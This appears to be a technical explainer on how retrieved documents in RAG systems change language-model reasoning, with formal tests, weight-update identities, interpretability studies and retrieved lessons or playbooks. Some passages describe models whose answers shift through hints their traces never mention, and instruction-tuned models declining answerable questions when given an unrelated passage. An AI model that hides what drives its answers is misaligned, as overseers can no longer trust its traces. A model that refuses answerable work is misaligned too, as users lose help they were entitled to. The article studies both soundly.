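# How retrieved context changes a language model's reasoning, and how far developers can predict and control it

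## What is retrieved context, and what would it mean for it to change reasoning?

Retrieved context is text that a software system fetches from outside a language model and places in the model's prompt alongside the user's question. For instance, when a customer asks an online shop's chatbot about a return, the software searches the shop's help pages and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Developers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the name for a model that could search an index of Wikipedia. RAG is meant to ground the model's answer, which means basing it on the supplied documents and not only on what the model learned in training.

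Added text can also change how long the model works on a question, whether it checks its result, and which source it follows when two disagree. Developers retrieve text to produce some of these changes, but others are accidental, and a developer may never notice them.

### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this for each token of the answer. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

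The probabilities depend partly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training. Anthropic defines pretraining as training a model on a large body of text to predict the next word from the words before it. The weights stay fixed after training, and what they encode about the world is called the model's parametric knowledge. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, which includes the developer's instructions, any retrieved passages and the user's question. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the amount of text a model can draw on while it writes, to a "working memory" separate from the training data. Retrieval changes only the prompt, not the weights.

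Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The network holds a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and each layer updates that list in two steps. First, the layer's attention heads compute how much each earlier token matters to the current one and copy information from the earlier positions in those proportions. Then a feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state separately. A sentence on a help page in the prompt can therefore affect the answer only through attention, since nothing else in the layer moves information between tokens. Most systems put retrieved documents in the prompt, where they act at the input level, while the model's own knowledge is in its parameters. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that addresses this difference by writing the documents into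 the feed-forward weights instead.

Many models write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that ordinary next-word prediction produces the trace, and that asking for an explanation of the reasoning in the prompt can be enough to get a model to write one. Newer models often do so without being asked. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, such text contains a restatement of the question, attempts at it, checks of intermediate results, and approaches that the model drops. Once written, the trace becomes input for the tokens that follow, so every token of the answer can draw on the trace as well as directly on the prompt.

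### From the question to the prompt

Developers use retrieval because a model's learned knowledge is fixed once training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this knowledge doesn't include a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Further training could add some of that material, but it requires access to the weights, costs more as the data grows, and can damage skills the model already had. With retrieval, the shop can edit a help page and the model can use the new text in its next answer.

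A small collection may not need search. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* advises developers to put the whole collection in the prompt if it is under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Larger collections need a retrieval pipeline. Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects* says that Claude turns on retrieval automatically when a project's files approach the context window limit.

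Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks. One commercial service, documented in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, uses chunks of 800 tokens by default, and each chunk shares 400 tokens with the next. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

The system may first rewrite the question as a better search query. It then runs a semantic search, a keyword search, or both. Semantic search compares vectors, so it can match text that shares no keywords with the query. In OpenAI's example, the query is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65% on semantic similarity despite having no keywords in common with it, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords but only 28% on semantic similarity. Keyword search is better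 at finding exact strings. For the query "Error code TS-999", semantic search may return general pages about error codes, so Anthropic recommends combining the two methods. A second model, called a reranker, can then score the results against the query. In Anthropic's tests, reranking narrowed 150 chunks to 20.

Finally, the software places the remaining chunks in the prompt, and the model writes its answer. OpenAI sets a default maximum of 20 chunks for the file search tool in its Assistants product. At 800 tokens each, these chunks can add 16,000 tokens of retrieved text to a question of perhaps 30 tokens.

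Search and ranking score a passage by its relevance to the query, so a high-scoring passage may still be false, outdated or insufficient to answer it. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, treat search results as a mixture of relevant documents, which contain or support the answer, distracting documents, which resemble the question but don't help answer it, and random documents, which do neither. Splitting documents into chunks can also separate a passage from the heading or date that gave it its meaning. In Anthropic's example, a chunk includes a sentence about a company's revenue growing by 3% but doesn't identify the company or the quarter.

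In this basic design the developer fixes the order of the steps, while in agentic retrieval the model decides what to search for and when to stop.

### Two paths from a document to an answer

Suppose a customer ordered a lamp 40 days ago, received it twelve days later, and now asks the shop's assistant whether a return is still possible. The search might turn up any of four documents:

- The 30-day policy: the shop takes goods back up to 30 days after the order.
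- The exceptions procedure: staff first check whether the item is faulty. If delivery took more than a week, they count the 30 days from delivery. If the return is still late and the item is unused, they offer store credit.
- The parking policy: four pages on where customers may leave their cars, for how long, and what the fines are.
- The old policy: a page from 2023 with a limit of 60 days.

Write Q for the question, D for the retrieved documents, C for the reasoning trace and A for the answer. Without retrieval, the model has a distribution p(C, A | Q): over many runs, each combination of trace and answer turns up with a certain frequency. With retrieval, the distribution is p(C, A | Q, D). The difference between the two is the whole effect of the documents. The probability rules split the second distribution into two factors:

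p(C, A | Q, D) = p(C | Q, D) × p(A | Q, D, C)

On the right-hand side, p(C | Q, D) describes which traces the model writes, and p(A | Q, D, C) describes which answer it gives once a trace is in place. D appears in both. A document can therefore reach the answer along two paths:

D → C → A (the document changes the trace, and the trace changes the answer)

D → A (the document changes the answer directly)

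*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes the same two paths for prompts in general. Its example of the direct path is a prompt with a misleading hint. The model switches to the hinted answer, but its trace barely changes and never mentions the hint.

Suppose the assistant has the 30-day policy and the exceptions procedure. In 80% of its traces it works through the procedure and accepts the return, and in the other 20% it stops at "40 is more than 30" and refuses. Adding the parking policy to the prompt could lower the 80% acceptance rate in two ways. In the first, the assistant works through the procedure in only 50% of traces, so acceptance falls to 50% and the entire effect occurs through the trace. In the second, the traces stay exactly as they were, but one in eight of those that reach "accept" ends in a refusal anyway, so acceptance falls to 70% and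 the entire effect is direct. A developer who reads the traces might be able to explain the drop to 50%, but nothing in them would explain the drop to 70%.

Jia and colleagues propose formal measures of both paths, and they treat a direct path from prompt to answer as a shortcut that makes the trace unfaithful. That standard would be too strict if applied to every detail of a retrieved document. An assistant that copies the returns address from a help page into its reply uses the direct path, and it doesn't need to write the address in its trace first. The direct path becomes a problem when it carries information that determines the answer.

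### Which changes are faults

A trace can change without anything being wrong, because a retrieved document adds premises, and new premises change what follows. If the assistant reasoned identically with and without the shop's rules, retrieving them would be pointless. A developer has to ask which property of the document changed the reasoning and then, separately, whether the trace shows that property's influence.

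The 30-day policy adds a fact to a method the model would use anyway (find the limit, count the days, compare). Without the policy, the assistant can only rely on what shops commonly allow, or reply that it depends. With it, the trace should contain the limit, the comparison with 40, and a refusal. The method and the care with which the model counts should stay the same.

When the prompt also contains the exceptions procedure, the method itself should change. The trace should now cover faults, account for the twelve days in transit, arrive at 28 days since delivery, and end in acceptance. It will probably be longer than before and in a different order, which is what the developer wanted from the document.

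*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests changes of this kind in a simulated bank with 698 documents, including internal procedures. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but the bank's policy for that card, together with the transaction history, requires the assistant to cancel it. Some of the assistant's tools appear only in the documentation, so retrieving a page can also make a new action available. Retrieved documents often don't produce the change the developer wants. When Shi and colleagues put all the necessary documents directly in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to search for them, the best model completed 39.69% of the tasks.

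The parking policy is irrelevant to the lamp, so adding it should change neither the trace nor the answer. If either changes, the cause is something unrelated to the question: the added text's length, position, tone or topic. Four pages might lead the model to check less, and stern paragraphs about fines might make it stricter about returns. Irrelevant text does affect reasoning in practice. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad mathematics problems. The average trace of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

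The old policy is harder to judge, because the right response depends on what else the model receives. The cases here leave out the exceptions procedure. If the assistant receives only the old policy, in a chunk that has lost its date, it will compare 40 with 60 and accept the return. The reasoning is sound, but the answer is wrong because of a fault in the shop's collection. If the assistant receives the old policy with its date, alongside the current one, it should compare the dates in its trace, set the 60-day limit aside, and refuse as before. If it receives two versions and nothing shows which is current, it should ask someone or pass the case on. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) includes this last situation. An AI system has to write an online retailer's operating policy from company records, some of which conflict, and only the simulated client can settle which version is in force.

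The old policy can also influence the answer without the trace showing it. Suppose the assistant cites the 30-day limit in its trace and works out that 40 days is too long, but still accepts the return, as it would under the 60-day rule. This hidden influence can accompany any of the other kinds of change. In the Shakespeare experiment, for example, Rodionov and colleagues found only brief remarks in Qwen3-32B's traces that dismissed the plays as irrelevant. A reader of one of those traces would see a tidy, somewhat short piece of mathematics, with no sign of the checks the model would have made without the plays.

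### The invariance test

Of all these changes, the ones that come from irrelevant text are the easiest to define precisely. Let N be a text with no bearing on the question. Adding N should leave the distribution of traces and answers as it was:

p(C, A | Q, D, N) = p(C, A | Q, D)

This is the invariance test. For the shop, a developer would ask the model the lamp question many times with the 30-day policy and the exceptions procedure, then many times with the parking policy added, and compare the results.

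Whether a text is relevant depends on the question, and a person has to judge it. The parking policy, for example, matters to a customer who plans to bring the lamp back by car. Relevance also depends on what else is in the prompt. If the parking policy is the only document there, it indicates that the search found nothing about returns, and an assistant instructed to answer only from the shop's documents should then decline. Yeh and Li tested a similar case by taking trivia questions that the model Gemma3-27B could answer unaided and supplying a single random document with each. The version of the model trained to follow instructions declined to answer 97.6% of them, against 3.8% for the version without that training. Developers would disagree about whether this is a failure or caution. The test is easier to interpret when both prompts being compared contain the relevant documents.

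The test compares distributions because single answers vary even when the context stays the same. For *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 return requests that depend on unclear clauses in Amazon's actual policy, such as what counts as "unused" for a given item. Four models handled them in conversation with simulated customers. The models reached different outcomes on identical cases, though repeated runs of the same model agreed more often than runs of different models. With that much variation, one run with the parking policy and one without it can't show whether the parking policy changed the answer. To tell a 90% acceptance rate from an 80% one, a developer needs roughly 200 runs with the policy and 200 without it, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

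Exact equality is also too strict a test. Each token depends on everything before it, and even trivial words affect the probabilities, so almost any added text will fail. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from a context and recomputed the next-token probabilities. In one case, deleting an "and" cut the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which made "significant" the most likely next word. When they asked the model whether the deletion would change its output, it predicted no change, so a developer cannot simply ask the model what had an effect. Developers instead have to choose the features that matter (the decision, the length of the trace, whether the model goes through the exceptions) and say in advance how large a shift in them is acceptable.

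A model that ignored every document would pass the invariance test, so developers also need a test that changes text relevant to the question. For example, if they replace "30 days" with "45 days" in the policy, the model's answer should change.

Another obstacle outside the laboratory is that developers often cannot see C. According to its *Reasoning models* documentation, OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning text but offers a summary and reports the exact number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. A shop that builds on one of these services can compare its assistant's answers and token use with and without the parking policy, but it needs a model that exposes the full trace to compare the reasoning steps.

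## How does added text change what the network computes?

A retrieved document can affect the answer only through attention, so the feed-forward network in each layer works only with a token's numbers after attention has altered them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that the layer would produce exactly the same output if the document were deleted and the feed-forward weights were changed in the right way.

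### Context as a change of weights

The proof is short for a simplified block, in which one attention layer feeds one feed-forward network. Here x is the token being processed and C is the context, for example a help page. A(x) is the attention layer's output at that token without the context, and A(C, x) is its output with the context. The difference, ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x), is everything the context contributes to that output.

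The feed-forward network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, W, and its later steps depend only on the result. With the context present, the result is W·A(C, x). To get the same result without the context, W needs a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(C, x)

Subtracting W·A(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW·A(x) = W·ΔA

Many matrices satisfy this equation. Dherin and colleagues take the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries:

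ΔW = (W·ΔA)·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W·ΔA, as required, because A(x)ᵀ·A(x) cancels the denominator ‖A(x)‖². Since ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, all its rows are multiples of a single row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. The change is very limited, because the new weights give the same result as the old ones for any input at right angles to A(x).

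As an example of the formula, suppose each token is represented by two numbers. Let W = diag(1, 2), which keeps the first number and doubles the second. Let A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). Then ΔA = (0, 1), W·ΔA = (0, 2) and ‖A(x)‖² = 1, so ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and W + ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 2). The original weights with the context give W·(1, 1) = (1, 2), and the changed weights without the context give the same output, (W + ΔW)·(1, 0) = (1, 2).

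The weight patch reproduces the context's effect only at the token it was computed for. Suppose the attention output at another token is (2, 0), and the context again adds (0, 1). The original weights with the context give W·(2, 1) = (2, 2), but the weights patched for the first token give (2, 4) without it. Replacing a help page exactly would therefore require a new patch at every token. Dherin and colleagues also computed a single approximate patch from up to 100 sample queries. In a one-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships (linear regression), this patch matched the context's effect on new queries more closely as the number of samples grew.

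### Extending the result to real models

Real blocks have skip connections, which add the attention output directly to the output of the feed-forward network, so part of the context's effect bypasses W. Dherin and colleagues account for this part by adding ΔA to the network's final bias, a list of numbers added to its result. They then apply the corrections to W and the bias layer by layer. In a ten-layer transformer, also trained on linear regression, the patched model without context matched the original model with context to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position and to the standard arrangement of normalisation steps. Its tests also used linear regression and covered a single step of generation.

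Gemma and Llama models have no such biases, so the correction for the skip connection has to be made elsewhere. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) make it in Llama with a rank-one change to the feed-forward network's output matrix, and in Gemma with a change to the scaling factors that follow the network. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, the correction is applied to the networks that process the token.

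Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 with a prompt that asked for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an irritated robot. They deleted the prompt and recomputed the patches for each new token. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model's top-ranked token matched the original's at every step. With a common 16-bit format, rounding errors reduced agreement to 87.5%, and a more stable version of the patch restored it to 100%.

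### What the identity shows

The identity applies to every kind of text in the same way. The shop's 30-day limit is a fact and its exceptions procedure is a method, but both reach the feed-forward network as a ΔA, as does the parking policy. The architecture has no separate channel through which a document could supply facts without affecting how the model works, so a developer who wants the assistant to take only facts from a page has to rely on what the model learned in training.

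But the identity doesn't predict what the assistant will do with the page. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. An untrained network that writes gibberish therefore satisfies it just as well as a model that follows the exceptions procedure correctly. The identity also contains A(C, x), so computing the patch requires first running the model with the document. A developer who wants to know whether the parking policy will change the lamp decision learns nothing from the patch beyond what that run already shows.

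Dherin and colleagues do make a stronger claim, that a model learns from its prompt in much the way it learned in training. They show that the patches form a sequence as the model reads more tokens of context, and that each step in this sequence can be written as a step of gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train models. They concede that the algebra alone is weak evidence, since any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written this way. Their better evidence is an experiment on linear regression, in which the implicit patches reduced the error about as fast as real training on the same examples, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

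It is an open question whether this carries over to a language model reading a returns policy. Goldwaser and colleagues warn that the existence of a patch doesn't imply the transformer runs such a learning algorithm. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the implicit update as one of several explanations for learning from a prompt, alongside attention heads that copy repeated patterns and Bayesian inference about the task.

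### Tracing an answer to the document or to memory

To find out which information a model uses, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. Several groups did this for RAG in 2024, with models that are now old and small. They used unfinished sentences such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which the model can complete from knowledge stored in its parameters or from a supplied document.

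One technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses the normal input, and the researcher saves all the hidden states. In the second, the researcher corrupts part of the input, such as the words "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The third run repeats the second but restores one of the saved states. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information needed for the answer. Another technique, attention blocking, stops one token from attending to another and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

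Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, applied both techniques to Llama-2 7B and Phi-2. They had GPT-4 write a short context for each of 1,209 factual sentences, with the answer appearing exactly once. Earlier research had found that models recall stored facts at the last word of the subject ("Needle"). Restoring the feed-forward output there raised the probability of the answer by 0.2 on average when Llama-2 had no context, but by only 0.0375 when it had one. With context present, blocking the final token's attention to the subject of the question cut the probability of the answer by less than 5%, while blocking its attention to the answer word in the context cut it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that the models take a "shortcut" by copying the answer from the context and making little use of what they have stored.

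The direction of this result is more secure than its size. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a later short report by largely the same team, gives a tenfold drop for Llama-2 instead of fivefold. It also assigns the 20% and 25% figures to a different condition, blocking the subject when there is no context, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The tracing comparison is also uneven, because Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject in the runs without context, but the subject and the entire context in the others. Restoring one state may have helped less in the runs with context simply because more of the input was corrupted. Every context also contained the correct answer, so copying it was sensible.

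In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) tested whether ATLAS, a model trained together with its own search component, relies more on a retrieved document or on its stored knowledge. They used only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a document, then replaced the answer in the document with a false one of the same type. ATLAS relied more on the document. Their tracing points to two processes inside the model, one that determines whether the context is relevant and another that copies from it.

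Their examples suggest that the relevance check can be crude. When asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS gave "Milan" a probability of 0.95 if the context named Milan as Sweden's official capital. When the context made Milan the capital of Italy instead, the answer returned to "Stockholm". But with the sentence "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", which doesn't mention capitals, the probability of "Milan" was 0.98. The word "Sweden" seems to have been enough to start the copying. These experiments don't cover current models or realistic pages, so behavioural tests are needed to measure how often current models follow a false document.

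### Why "context heads" are hard to control

A developer who wants to control how much a model copies from a document could try to find the attention heads that do the copying and turn them up or down. Some heads matter much more than others for reading a long prompt. In *HeadMem* (2026), switching off 16 selected heads of the 1,024 in a Llama model lowered its score on a long-context test from 82.5 to 54.4, and switching off the top 64 lowered it to 7.1. Switching off 64 random heads left a median score of 48.2 across ten trials, so some of the damage comes from losing any 64 heads, but the selected heads clearly have a specific role. They match words in the question to the same words in the context and, in Llama, attend to whatever comes next. They miss evidence that shares no words with the question.

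To control the model through such heads, a developer needs each head to be important and to have the same effect from one document to the next. An earlier method assumed this consistency. It sorted heads into "context heads", which promote the document's answer, and "memory heads", which promote the answer stored in the model's parameters, and it removed whichever set the developer wanted to weaken. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested the assumption on knowledge conflicts, cases in which a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

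Li and colleagues used two kinds of conflict. In a substitution conflict, one sentence gives a false answer, such as the wrong capital for a country. In a coherent conflict, a whole paragraph supports the false answer with plausible evidence. They took the four heads of the model Gemma-2b that ranked highest as context heads in substitution conflicts, and measured them again in coherent conflicts. Two of the four had become memory heads, with their effects on the probability of the document's answer changing from +0.13 to −0.17 and from +0.11 to −0.13.

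The effect of removing larger components also depended on the prompt. Removing almost any attention or feed-forward module made the stored answer less likely when the prompt contained no conflict, but more likely in coherent conflicts. Li and colleagues looked for modules whose removal favoured the stored answer in all three situations. Across 26 layers, they found six attention modules and one feed-forward module, but removing a whole layer never had that effect in all three.

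A head computes its output from hidden states that depend on the document and all the earlier layers, so its role can change even though its weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues give a theoretical example of a two-layer transformer whose second-layer head can either copy from the context or recall a fact. Copying requires information from the first-layer head, so if a developer removes only that head, the second head recalls the fact instead. Both heads look like context heads when removed one at a time, but a developer who removes both to strengthen recall destroys it.

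Something similar happened in Gemma-2b. In coherent conflicts, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03 with all heads in place. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had raised the probability when removed alone.

Suppose the shop's developer wants the assistant to give less weight to outdated pages. The developer finds the context heads by testing pages that each contain one wrong number, then weakens those heads. A later search might return an outdated page that explains the 60-day limit over several paragraphs, with reasons and examples. Weakening the same heads could make the assistant more likely to follow that page's old limit, and the developer would have no warning. Some heads have the same effect across types of conflict, and Li and colleagues used them to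 build a more reliable steering method, but developers can check that consistency only for the types of conflict they test.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) criticises studies that identify one fixed set of retrieval heads for overlooking how a model's use of its heads changes from one generated token to the next. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so a head that matters when the assistant looks up the limit may not matter when it looks up the delivery date.

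*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more stable pattern in the hidden states. The prompts listed facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." Zhou recorded how the state at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, and averaged the change over many lists. The average change encoded the position of the fact in the list and hardly anything about the person. Zhou then added these averaged changes to the states for new lists of four facts, with different names and foods. The models answered with the fact at the corresponding position in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did this. The state therefore holds something like "read the second fact", and the context determines what the second fact is. If a search returned the same facts in a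 different order, the internal state would differ even if the answer stayed the same.

### How relevant, distracting and random documents differ inside the model

Yeh and Li compared models' hidden states when the prompt included relevant, distracting or random documents. They tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, Natural Questions contains real Google queries, PopQA asks about less well-known facts, and StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take several steps. They classed a question as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly without a document, and as hard otherwise. For each question, they retrieved 20 passages from a very large text collection and used GPT-5 to identify the relevant and distracting ones. The random documents were passages retrieved for a different question.

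Yeh and Li recorded the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. At the final layer, adding a random document moved this state far from where it was with no document, while adding a relevant document moved it only a little. They had expected the opposite. The further the state moved, the more often the model declined to answer.

A likely explanation is that the last state mostly reflects what the model is about to write. A reply that declines to answer begins differently from one that answers, so the states before them are far apart. On an easy question, a relevant document leads to the same answer the model would have given without it, so the state changes little.

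Yeh and Li draw a stronger conclusion for hard questions, where relevant documents also moved the state only slightly. They take this as a sign that such documents often fail to influence the model enough. Their accuracy figures don't fit that reading well. By definition, the model got none of the hard questions right without a document, but with a relevant one, Gemma answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly. The document must have supplied those answers or helped the model recall them, so a small movement of the state can accompany a large effect on the answer. A simple classifier trained on the states could also tell whether a prompt included a relevant document, usually with high accuracy, even though the states lay close together.

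The network separates some types of document in earlier layers than others. In Llama4-17B, the states for random, relevant and distracting documents all overlapped at layer 12. By layer 23, the states for random documents had separated from the rest. Those for relevant and distracting documents began to separate only at about layer 35 and still partly overlapped at the final layer. This is a problem for retrieval systems because a search engine is likely to return distracting documents by mistake. A model should easily distinguish a parking policy from a returns policy, but it would find it much harder to distinguish returns policies for two different classes of goods.

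Between layers 35 and 46, the states for relevant documents moved back towards the states for no document. Yeh and Li infer that the late layers favour parametric knowledge over the document. This seems to contradict Wadhwa and colleagues, who found that models mostly ignore parametric knowledge when they have a context, but the two studies measured different things. Wadhwa and colleagues blocked a source of information and watched the answer change, which is evidence about causes. Yeh and Li measured how similar the states were, and the late states could become similar because the model is about to write a similar answer, whatever the source of that answer. Showing that the late layers suppress the document would require an experiment that intervenes in those layers.

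Real prompts usually contain several documents. When Yeh and Li combined one relevant document with three distracting or three random ones, the final state stayed near its position for the relevant document alone. They conclude that one good document stabilises the model and that developers can retrieve broadly. Accuracy on easy questions mostly supports this. With three distracting documents added, Gemma's score on TriviaQA fell only from 90.4% to 82.6%. On hard StrategyQA questions, though, its score fell from 44.3% to 27.9%, and with all 20 retrieved documents it was 24.2%. These figures are rough because Gemma had only 45 hard questions in that dataset, but the other two models' scores on hard StrategyQA questions also fell when Yeh and Li added distracting documents.

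The largest effect in the study is the gap between models trained to follow instructions and models without that training. Yeh and Li compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama with the base versions. (Qwen's developers didn't release a base version.) In the base models, random documents barely moved the final state. The table gives the results for easy TriviaQA questions, all of which the tuned models could answer without a document.

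| Model | Document | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B, base | relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Gemma3-27B, base | distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemma3-27B, base | random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemma3-27B, tuned | relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemma3-27B, tuned | distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Gemma3-27B, tuned | random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
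| Llama4-17B, base | random | 91.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama4-17B, tuned | random | 38.7% | 2.5% | 58.8% |

The tuned Gemma model could answer these questions on their own, but it answered almost none of them with one unrelated passage added. The base model still got 89.4% right with the passage. The knowledge was evidently still in the tuned model's weights. Yeh and Li conclude that instruction tuning can suppress a model's use of what it knows when the context is irrelevant.

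The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. The models received an instruction along with the question and the document, but the appendix includes only the prompts for grading answers and for sorting documents. If the instruction was to answer from the document, then declining was the correct response for a model trained to follow instructions, and the base model scored well because it followed the instruction less closely. The grading prompt supports this reading, since its example of declining is a reply that the document lacks sufficient information. Wording is unlikely to explain all of it, because the tuned Llama model still answered 38.7% of its easy questions correctly with a random document.

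A developer could separate the two causes by running the same questions and random documents under two instructions, one that restricts the model to the document and one that also allows it to use its own knowledge. If the tuned model answered correctly under the second instruction, the wording of the first would have caused most of the refusals. If it still declined, its training would be the cause.

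## Can developers change reasoning on purpose by retrieving methods and worked examples?

Developers can change how a model works on a task by retrieving a method for it, such as the shop's exceptions procedure, and some tests show large gains. The gains tend to be largest when the retrieved text gives specific steps the model would not have found by itself. General advice often helps no more than unrelated text of the same length, and worked examples can lower the scores of models that already reason well.

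### What systems retrieve besides facts

A worked example is a problem with its full solution, which the model can imitate. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, and its worked example is usually a trajectory, a record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions in an earlier task. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for one type of task, and sometimes scripts and templates. A lesson is a short piece of advice that a model writes after reviewing earlier attempts.

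*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that such text changes reasoning. The researchers had a model review its own reasoning traces, identify recurring steps, and write each one up as a short named instruction. With the relevant instructions in the prompt, the model used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens and was at least as accurate as before. Shorter traces alone would prove little. In another experiment, adding Shakespeare's plays to the context also shortened traces, but accuracy fell.

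### ReasoningBank: lessons from earlier attempts

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of lessons for agents that browse websites and fix software. Each entry holds a past task, the agent's trajectory and up to three lessons. When a new task arrives, an embedding model finds the most similar stored task, and the system adds that task's lessons to the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. The system also tells the agent to discuss at each step whether to use each lesson. After the attempt, the model that runs the agent judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The model then writes new lessons from both successes and failures, and the system adds them to the store without removing old ones.

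In one test, a customer asked for the date of their first purchase. Without the store of lessons, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the latest date. With it, the agent retrieved a lesson that led it to open the full order history and find the correct date.

The main test used 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Adding memory to the agent raised its success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps.

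Retrieving lessons from more past tasks did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 49.7% of the 187 shopping tasks with lessons from one past task and 44.4% with lessons from four. The difference is only ten tasks, but the success rate fell with each additional past task. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons bring conflicts or noise.

### Agentic Context Engineering: a growing playbook

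Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, favored a long context instead. Their system, ACE, keeps a long "playbook" of separate entries and relies on the model to pick out the relevant ones. An entry might be a strategy, a common mistake or a piece of working code, and it includes counts of how often the model marked it helpful and how often harmful.

ACE gives the same model three jobs. As the generator, it attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and notes which entries helped or misled it. As the reflector, it reviews the attempt and extracts lessons. As the curator, it turns the lessons into a few new entries, which ordinary code then merges into the playbook. A later step removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

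Small updates matter because models are bad at rewriting a long memory. In a trial of an earlier system that rewrote its whole memory at each update, the memory shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no memory.

The main test was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reflector was given correct answers, and to 57.2% when it was not. In the second case, the reflector could still use whether the agent's code ran as feedback. Without such feedback, the results were mixed. On FiNER, which tests labelling financial reports with 139 categories, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without correct answers. On a test of financial calculations, it rose from 67.5% to 78.5% under the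 same conditions.

ReasoningBank did best with lessons from one task, while ACE did well with a long playbook. These results are compatible because ReasoningBank's extra lessons came from less similar tasks, whereas ACE's entries held details of the apps and reports the model was working with.

### Written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections. The agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and files, makes the skill folders available, and the agent decides which ones to open. A skill changes only when someone edits it, unless the developer adds an automatic update step.

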